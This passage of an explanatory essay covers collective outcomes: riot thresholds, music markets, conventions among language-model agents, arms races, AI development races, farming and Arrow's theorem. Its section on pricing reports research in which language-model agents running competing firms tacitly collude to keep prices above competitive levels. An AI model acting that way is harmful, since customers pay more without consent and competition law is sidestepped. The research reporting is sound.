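If 60 percent of people have joined the riot so far, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will have joined by the next step. The riot stops growing when r = F(r), where r is the share of people who have joined and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or less.

The jump also occurs when thresholds are less artificial than a row from 0 to 99. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only their spread. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people riot, and with 13, nearly everybody does. The change comes at about 12.2, where the chain of recruits first lasts long enough to reach the large group in the middle of the curve. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason for such a break, and few people would think to look for its cause in such a small difference.

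An observer who knew every threshold could predict the outcome of the simple model. But people may pay more attention to friends than to strangers, in which case the observer would also need to know who was friends with whom. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 people rioting in a crowd of 100. He has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them are rioting. If each friend counts double, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. When Granovetter and his collaborators added friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result for most settings was a single rioter, compared with a hundred when there were no friendships.

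The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 gather at random. The probability that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, in which case nobody riots. In another 14 percent of crowds, exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1, so one person riots alone. Just over half of all crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the city as a whole has the thresholds for a full riot. Knowing every resident's threshold would not be enough for the police to predict whether a particular crowd will riot.

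Real crowds may be less sensitive to small changes in who is present than crowds in the threshold model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity in the model. If somebody with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins after seeing one rioter, the riot can spread even if nobody has a threshold of 1. Part of the model's unpredictability therefore comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly.

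### What an invisible-hand explanation has to show

In *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978), the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that an invisible-hand explanation must describe a process in which many people, each pursuing their own aims, produce an overall pattern without intending to. Each step must be something people would ordinarily do. Pointing out that the pattern is useful does not explain it, because many useful arrangements never come about.

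Menger's account of money meets this standard because he explains who acts first, why they benefit from accepting a widely traded good, and why others copy them. The fact that money makes trade easier would not be enough by itself. Ullmann-Margalit also separated the question of how an institution arose from that of why it persists. An institution's benefits may help explain why it persists, but only if something removes or changes institutions without such benefits. Hayek's claim that existing institutions had displaced less effective rivals needs evidence about those rivals and about how people came to abandon them.

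Even an account that describes every step of a process is wrong about history if the process never took place. Schelling's model shows how a city could become segregated without discrimination, but discrimination was widespread in American cities. Similarly, a riot that grows as each person joins once enough others have may look the same as one that somebody planned. Researchers usually observe such events only once, which makes it hard to tell which account is correct.

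### Eight histories of the same music market

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by running the same history several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. They let participants listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

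The researchers randomly assigned this second set of participants to eight "worlds". Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and participants saw only their own world's download counts. Differences between the worlds could therefore come only from chance in who arrived and what they chose.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If m is a song's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs, then

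G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ).

G is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads, and it approaches 1 when one song out of many gets them all. If there are only two songs and one gets three-quarters of the downloads, G is 0.25. A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 2 percent of downloads in one world, 5 percent in another and 8 percent in a third has an unpredictability of 4 percentage points.

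Showing people the download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. In one experiment the researchers arranged the songs at random on the screen, and in another they listed them in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. The ranked list made success more unequal and less predictable than the random arrangement did.

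Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody could follow the crowd. On average, better songs did better. The best ones never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Because "quality" here means only what this audience liked when left alone, it is a fair test of whether the market added up their tastes, which it did only roughly. Within any one world, people seemed to agree strongly about which songs were good, so the winners would have looked obvious afterwards.

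In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed some of the 12,207 participants inverted popularity figures, which made the least popular songs look like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so whoever controlled the chart could not fully control which songs won. Marketing and reviews probably make social influence stronger in the music business than it was on the experiment's website, but listeners there can also hear a song many times and change their minds.

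### Conventions among language models

Groups of AI agents are easier to study than groups of people because researchers can set the agents' memories and run the same group again. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. They repeatedly paired up 24 copies of one model at random and had each copy name a letter from a list of ten. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt contained a record of its last five encounters but no mention of the group.

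Groups running on three of the four models each settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on one. The researchers had rewarded only matches between pairs, so no one chose the group-wide agreement.

Some letters won much more often than chance would predict, even with models that showed no preference at first. When only Q and M were available, copies of the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter they chose M about 56 percent of the time, and groups of copies tended to settle on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model reacted to failure. A copy that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85 percent of the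 time. With the letters swapped, a copy chose Q only 45 percent of the time.

Each copy does have the bias, but only in its response to certain histories. A test of one copy with an empty memory will not find it, yet interaction between copies turns it into a strong group preference. AI developers may miss this kind of bias because they mostly check their systems one at a time.

The researchers then added copies that always played the losing letter. The share of the group needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Unlike the earlier convention, the new one was someone's choice, because the researchers picked the letter and made a minority impose it. A few determined members may easily steer a group that has no collective control over its customs.

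Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg doubted that anything had emerged. They argued that the models probably matched the task to coordination games in their training data, which end in agreement. They also thought agreement was trivial, because each copy repeats whatever worked last time. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every response was "one opponent". They added that sticking with the first successful letter is a good strategy against a single partner but makes agreement in the group harder, because different pairs begin with different letters. A minority was also able to overturn the group's agreement, which they argued would not have happened if the models were reproducing a known outcome.

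The reply convincingly answers the objection that the models had memorised the outcome. But they may still have learned how to coordinate from human writing, in which case the experiment shows models reproducing a human habit. The experiment also tested only models from 2023 and 2024, in groups made up of copies of a single model, and the conventions were letters of the alphabet, which are hardly controversial.

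### Prices that no seller agreed on

Firms increasingly let software set their prices. Sellers who agree to keep prices high break the law in most countries, but pricing programs may arrive at high prices without any agreement. The firms' owners may like this result even if they never asked for it, but the customers who pay the higher prices neither chose nor want them.

The early evidence came from Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in each situation. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had two such programs compete in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge above competitive prices, punish a rival that undercut them, and then return to the high price. *Institutional AI* (2026), reviewing this literature, adds that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on what each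 program can observe.

Critics questioned both the finding and its relevance. Some showed that prices can stay high because the programs have not tried enough alternatives to learn better, rather than because they are cooperating. Others showed that prices can become competitive if a program also learns from what it would have earned at other prices. Q-learning programs also need long, costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so few firms would want to use them.

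Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two language-model agents in charge of competing firms and told them in plain language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was a computer. The agents could see each other's prices but could not otherwise communicate. They soon set prices well above the competitive level.

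Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Prices were too high with both, but the first version brought profits close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. To find out why, Fish and colleagues paused the simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. When the simulation continued, prices rose substantially. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the effect on prices. An August 2026 revision of the paper found similar behaviour with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and also when the two firms used different pricing algorithms.

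Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, looked more closely at what happens when sellers use different models. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.33, since no firm can then gain by changing its price alone, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 2.05. At that higher price each firm earns 0.20 per period. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others drop to 0.08, so every firm has a strong temptation to undercut. Lee measured collusion as

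Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the profit at the joint maximum. A Δ of 1 means that the firms did as well as a monopolist.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Markets of four Claude agents reached a Δ of 0.79 and markets of four Gemini agents 0.72, but DeepSeek agents reached only 0.24. GPT agents gained nothing, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Prices that high hurt the sellers too, so a high price alone does not prove that programs have learned to cooperate.

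Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini agents were more collusive than the single-model markets would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest prices. Only markets with one agent of each kind were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Of the three models that made a profit, Gemini earned the least, because the others priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so fear of such weak retaliation may explain only part of why prices stay up.

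Firms can also avoid competing by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms run by language models chose how much to produce of two goods, and each tended to leave its rival the good that the rival could make more cheaply. Some of this may have been ordinary specialisation, which can happen without collusion.

None of these simulated markets has thousands of products, new competitors, or a manager who overrides a strange price. The evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. Lee reports that a study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered, as it did in the simulations. The study does not show how the programs kept prices high, and nobody has yet shown that language models raise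 prices in this way in a real market.

Competition law usually looks for an agreement, and in this case there may not be one. Telling the agents not to collude may not help either. Lee reports an experiment with language-model firms in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but a mechanism that enforced the rules from outside did. A regulator could use such a mechanism without having to determine intent, as long as it could see the programs' prices and impose penalties.

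## How competition compels choices that every competitor regrets

The sellers in Lee's simulated markets gained by holding back from price cuts, while their customers paid more. But competitors often fail to hold back even when they know they would all gain from it. Two neighbouring states, for example, may both buy weapons even though each expects an arms race to leave them both poorer and no safer.

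### Two states that would rather not arm

Suppose each state can arm or hold back. In the table, the first number in each pair is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets. Higher is better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each can shorten his own sentence by confessing, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

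Both states understand their situation, and talking would not be enough to help them. Even if they promised each other not to arm, each would still gain by breaking the promise, and nothing makes the promise binding. Each state gains 1 point by arming, whatever the other does, but loses 2 points when the other arms, so if both arm, both end up worse off than if neither had.

The problem changes if arming against an unarmed neighbour is worth only 2, perhaps because it might start a war by accident. A then prefers to hold back if B holds back, and to arm if B arms. Economists call this an assurance game, though people often call it a prisoner's dilemma. States in an assurance game mainly need a reliable way to see what the other is doing, while states in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating.

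The American biologist Garrett Hardin described the trap for many players in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). His herders share a pasture that is open to all. Each keeps the whole profit from an extra cow, but everyone suffers from the thinner grass. Suppose that there are ten herders, and that an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner and does 3 worth of damage, spread evenly. The owner bears 0.3 of the damage and comes out 0.7 ahead. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 3. With a benefit b to the owner and total damage d shared among n herders, the trap exists when

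d/n < b < d.

The left side means that each herder gains by adding a cow, and the right side means that everyone loses if they all do. A single owner never faces this conflict, because when n is 1, d/n equals d. As n grows, d/n shrinks, so more harmful acts benefit the person who does them. Hardin's pasture had no rules about grazing, though many real pastures did.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson had made a similar argument about groups with a common interest. A farmer who pays for a campaign against a tax bears the full cost of his contribution but shares the benefit with every farmer in the country. Large groups may therefore do nothing about an interest that all their members share. This helps explain why Adam Smith's merchants could combine and his farmers could not. Olson allowed for exceptions. One member may have enough at stake to act alone,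 a government may compel people to contribute, or an organisation may offer something that only members get, such as insurance.

### What changes when the same parties meet again

If the two states face the same choice every year, arming one year can lead the other state to arm the next. Let δ be the probability that there will be another round. Suppose each state holds back until the other arms, and then arms for good. A state that always holds back can expect 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that arms now gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as arming when δ is 1/2 or more.

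Secrecy makes this harder. If a cheat collects 4 for k rounds before the other state finds out, the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 0.8, restraint can survive if cheating goes undiscovered for three rounds (0.8³ = 0.51) but not if it goes undiscovered for four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because when two states both arm every year, neither can do better by stopping alone. Repetition does not help if both know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by arming in that round, so a promise of restraint in the round before is not credible either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Repetition helps less in a large group, because a herder who sees a neighbour cheat may be able to retaliate only by overgrazing too, which harms everyone. The threat of retaliation also does not deter cheating if cheating once can win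 the whole contest or end it in a catastrophe.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest of that last kind, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

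Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, differences in ability are small, so a team can easily make up for them by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut gains the team ε·es/μ. But if the team was going to win anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

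s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each drop half their precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams drop four-fifths, and it is 80 percent. None of them has gained any advantage by this, because each still wins with probability 1/n, exactly as if all had kept to full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, in percent:

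| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

The paper's abstract says that more information increases the danger, but this is always true only in comparison with total ignorance. Knowing about rivals increases the danger in the first row and reduces it in the third. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When all capabilities are known, the strongest team takes risks if another is close behind. When capability matters a lot, a close rival creates more danger than a weak team's risk-taking, because weak teams seldom win.

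More teams usually make the race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception here too. If teams know only their own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

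### How much depends on the model's assumptions

In this model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a team with a lower score win sometimes. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance. When m is lower, luck matters more, so teams gain less by cutting corners and are more careful. In one of their examples, public knowledge of every team's capability is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above it.

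Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds by 1959. The Americans hurried to catch up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. Better information might well have slowed them earlier. But even after learning that they had been ahead, they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so the false estimates explain only part of the race.

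The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also choose only once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any time, between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, advances at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

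Their formulas also show when the firms would regret racing. Let α − β be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both advance at full speed, and λ the risk of disaster per year above the threshold, taken as constant. Two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold do better by both keeping to the threshold than by both racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the risk of disaster has to exceed 5 percent a year before the two firms would prefer not to race. At 3 percent, both firms prefer the race and get what they want, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The losers are everyone else who would suffer in the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh leave those people's losses out of the firms' calculations, and note that restraint would be easier if the firms counted them.

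Much as in the repeated dilemma, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives a similar result for firms that can stop only once, and permanently. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, as in the assurance game. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said something close to this in January 2026. But if news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster, and if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who never stops, they always do so. Faster news can make things worse at middling levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop has a reason to wait and stop second. Both papers assume that the firms know how large the risk is, but real AI firms disagree about that.

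The risk also depends on e, which compares what a team loses if a rival succeeds with what it loses in a disaster. A firm that fears a smaller market share in the first case and extinction in the second should have an e close to 0. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, μ = 1 and all capabilities known, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 reduces the risk of disaster from 67 percent to about 10 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that must either pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or race at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If they think an uncontrolled AI would be worse than a rival's victory, self-interest can lead them to a moratorium.

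Experiments can partly test whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or Unsafe and moved a step and a half. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but a player who finished first or tied risked a setback. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

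Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting data, that a higher maximum risk would make people play safe. They found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. Players were much more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. These patterns fit the idea that unsafe choices in a race lead to more unsafe choices, but the researchers found them after their hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again with new data.

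The game was also less harsh than a prisoner's dilemma, since two players who both chose Unsafe earned 2.0 each that round, while two who both chose Safe earned only 1.0. Players who took risks endangered only themselves, so the experiment cannot show how people act when their haste endangers everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI models play the same game and found that their policies were more extreme than people's.

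### Replacement without persuasion

All these competitors choose to race because holding back looks worse. A practice can also become dominant without anyone giving in to pressure if the people who follow it multiply faster than the rest.

Suppose 1 percent of a population follows some practice, and that their numbers grow by 3 percent a year while everyone else's grow by 1 percent. Children do as their parents did and nobody ever changes sides. The ratio of followers to others starts at 1/99 and grows each year by a factor of 1.03/1.01. The followers pass half of the total after

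t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.01) ≈ 234 years.

By then the number of followers has grown about a thousandfold, and the number of other people about tenfold. The practice has become dominant without its followers persuading or harming anyone. The harm begins when both groups reach a limit, such as the amount of land, because from then on one group can grow only if the other shrinks.

Selection of this kind is harder to stop than a race between known rivals. An enforceable agreement could bind two states or five firms. But if 99 percent of a population agree to reject a practice and the other 1 percent do not, the agreement only delays the result. People also don't have to regret their own choices. Those who follow the practice may like their way of life, and the others never took it up. They might all dislike the resulting world, which none of them chose.

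### What farming cost the first farmers

The spread of farming is the best-known historical case, because farming seems to have made people both more numerous and less healthy. It began in the Near East around 10,000 BCE and spread to Europe, North Africa and South Asia. *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers* (2022) summarises the usual explanation for the population growth. Farmers could store surplus food, and mothers weaned their babies earlier and had the next child sooner. Settled life close to animals also brought more infectious disease, and farmers' diets led to more nutritional deficiencies.

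Most of the evidence about health comes from bones. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), research since the 1980s has largely confirmed, with occasional exceptions, that adults became shorter when their societies took up farming. Early farmers had a narrower range of nutrients and a greater risk of famine than hunter-gatherers. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. They found that growth was impaired among the early farmers and took about 6,000 years to recover.

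The harm from farming varied by region. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) points to many regions where hunter-gatherers and farmers differed less in body size, diet and disease than the classic studies suggested. Skeletal evidence can also be misleading. An illness marks bone only if the person survives it for some time, so a healthier population may leave more skeletons with signs of disease. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024) reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, those who spend more time farming have less time to sit and rest. Children in farming societies also tend to start work younger.

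Farming could spread despite such costs because a people whose adults are shorter and sicker can still outnumber its neighbours if it raises more children. Genetic evidence suggests this mattered in Europe. Robinson (2010), in *Ancient DNA Indicates Farmers, not Just Farming, Spread West*, describes work by Wolfgang Haak and colleagues on DNA from an ancient graveyard in Germany. Their work supports the view that farmers from the east moved into Europe and replaced or mixed with the people there, rather than only passing on their seeds and methods.

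Some foragers surely chose to farm, and could have had good reasons, while others may have taken it up because farmers had occupied their hunting grounds. Nobody knows whether early farmers regretted the change, or even noticed it, since it usually took many generations. There is good evidence that farming spread widely while making many farmers less healthy. The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that humanity never had any control over its history, though some writers use it to argue this.

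### Free choices on a narrowing path

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used selection to defend part of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims. Many prefer constructivism, which holds that social groups shape technology through their interests, arguments and tastes, and they can cite detailed histories that clearly show this.

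Dafoe argued that both sides can be right at different scales. An engineer, a firm or a government may have a real choice between two designs and may make it for reasons of religion, habit or office politics. Over centuries and across many societies, however, military and economic competition affects which of those choices last. Groups that choose badly lose wars or trade, and then copy their rivals or disappear. Dafoe called this theory military-economic adaptationism and treated it as one case of a broader theory of selection. The broader theory is also compatible with constructivist views, because factors other than war and trade can determine which technologies survive.

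Japan shows how both claims can be true of one country. From the 1630s its rulers kept most foreigners out and let its once advanced gunmaking stagnate. They could do this safely for more than two centuries because the country was at peace and surrounded by sea. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Within twenty years a new government had introduced conscription and was equipping its army with Western weapons. The Japanese had several options and argued fiercely about how to respond, but they could hardly have carried on as before.

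The most popular statement of the general claim is *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which many parties compete for one thing and any of them can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, the rest copy them or drop out, and those who remain are soon back in the same relative position without the thing they gave up. Alexander took the figure of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In an excerpt collected in *Notes From Moloch*, he explains that speaking of the system as an agent makes it clearer how unlike an agent it is.

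Alexander's examples range from overfishing to population growth that consumes every gain in food. He thought only a "Gardener", an all-powerful being that cared about human values, could end such traps for good, and he hoped people would build one. The essay covers so many cases partly because it groups together problems that need different remedies. Overfishing is a collective action problem among people who could agree on quotas. Population growth can work by selection, which an agreement among only some people will not stop.

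Alexander also named several things that keep competition from driving societies to the worst outcome. Societies may have resources to spare, there are physical limits to how hard anyone can work, competitors sometimes have to please customers, and people can coordinate. His critics think these restraints are stronger than he allowed.

### How narrow the path is

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the traps become much weaker if people are 95 percent selfish instead of completely so. How much this helps depends on how the harm to others compares with the gain. Suppose "95 percent selfish" means a person counts a loss to others as one-twentieth of a loss to himself. He will then refuse an act only if it harms others more than twenty times as much as it benefits him. Hardin's ten herders would still add their cows, because each gains 0.7 and the other nine together lose 2.7. A factory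 owner who could save £1,000 by poisoning a town's water would refuse, because the harm would exceed £20,000. A little kindness therefore prevents the worst acts but still allows many ordinary harmful ones, and it may die out if unkind competitors keep winning.

Whether they keep winning depends on how strong selection is. If the followers in the earlier example had grown by 1.1 percent a year instead of 3, they would have needed about 4,600 years to become a majority, and few customs stay the same for that long. If they had grown by 3 percent but 2 percent of them had given up the practice each year, their numbers would have risen by only about 0.9 percent a year, and their share of the population would have shrunk despite their higher birth rate.

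Slack also weakens selection. A group has slack when it can survive without doing the most competitive thing, as Japan could because the sea protected it. Rich countries have a lot of slack. Sweden and the United States have competed in the same world markets for generations with very different taxes and welfare systems. Competition may rule out some arrangements while leaving a wide choice among the rest, and a country cannot blame its rivals for which of those it picks.

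The historian Alex Roland makes a similar point about weapons. He compares military technology to an open door, which lets people go through without forcing them to. For example, the main powers in Europe held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, even when they faced defeat. This shows that a state in a desperate fight may leave an available weapon unused. It does not show that states are free to ignore such weapons, since each side kept its stocks and held back partly because it expected the other to retaliate.

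Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, objects to the historical evidence for a narrow path. If only societies with cities, writing and armies count as civilised, then all civilisations will have had them. But Cahokia, in North America, became a large and powerful society without writing, and Stone Age Britons who lived by simple farming built Silbury Hill, which is comparable in age and volume to the pyramids at Giza. The surviving remains are also a biased sample, so a historian who judges by them will overestimate how many societies built in stone. In the second century, for example, the Kushan people built wooden towers over a hundred metres high near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

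Some determinists reply that only the path to modern industry matters. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner thought that technical change was more regular under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can yet say which older technologies were dead ends. If the cause was cheap coal, most earlier choices about technology made little difference, but if it was printing or a long peace, different choices mattered.

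Maas's examples are strong evidence against the idea that technology develops in the same way everywhere, but weaker evidence against Dafoe, whose theory allows societies to differ when they do not compete. Cahokia and Rome, for example, never fought each other. A fairer test of Dafoe's theory would be neighbours who fought or traded with each other for centuries. Maas grants that farming states tended to absorb the herding peoples around them, but adds that some peoples without a central bureaucracy prospered beside empires and outlasted them.

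## Why a group may lack a coherent collective choice

The parties to an arms race can end it by agreement only if they can settle on terms. Groups often fail to set goals, which Chin and colleagues list as the first condition of control, because their members quarrel or do not care. But a group can fail even when all its members know what they want, vote honestly and accept the result.

### Three voters and three options

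Suppose a town council has three members, some money left over, and three ways to use it.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | tax cut | clinic | repay debt |
| Ben | clinic | repay debt | tax cut |
| Cara | repay debt | tax cut | clinic |

Ann and Cara prefer the tax cut to the clinic. Ann and Ben prefer the clinic to repaying debt. Ben and Cara prefer repaying debt to the tax cut. Whichever option the council picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. Each councillor has a clear ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this paradox in 1785.

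Ordinary voting procedure tends to hide the circle. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants the tax cut can start with the clinic against the debt. The clinic wins that vote and then loses to the tax cut. With the same preferences, the other two orders produce the other two winners.

Three voters can rank three options in 216 possible combinations, 12 of which form a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur 5.6 percent of the time. The figure rises to nearly 9 percent for a very large electorate, and further with more options. But real preferences are not random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer.

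### What Arrow proved

Condorcet had found a fault in one procedure. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without some fault of this kind. He set five conditions, here in their modern form:

- The procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have (universal domain).
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle (ordering).
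- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group (the weak Pareto principle).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are two or more people and three or more options. Majority voting meets every condition except ordering.

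The councillors' three rankings are enough to show why. A set of people is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive set of at least two people can be split into two camps. Suppose one camp has Ann's ranking, the other has Ben's, and everyone outside the set has Cara's. Both camps prefer the clinic to repaying debt, so the group does too. If the group also ranks the clinic above the tax cut, Ben's camp has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, the group ranks the tax cut at least as high as the clinic and therefore above repaying debt, so Ann's camp has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. By independence, the winning camp will prevail whenever opinion on its pair divides the same way, and a longer argument shows that the camp is decisive on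 every pair. Every decisive set of two or more people therefore contains a smaller one. Repeated splitting ends with a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

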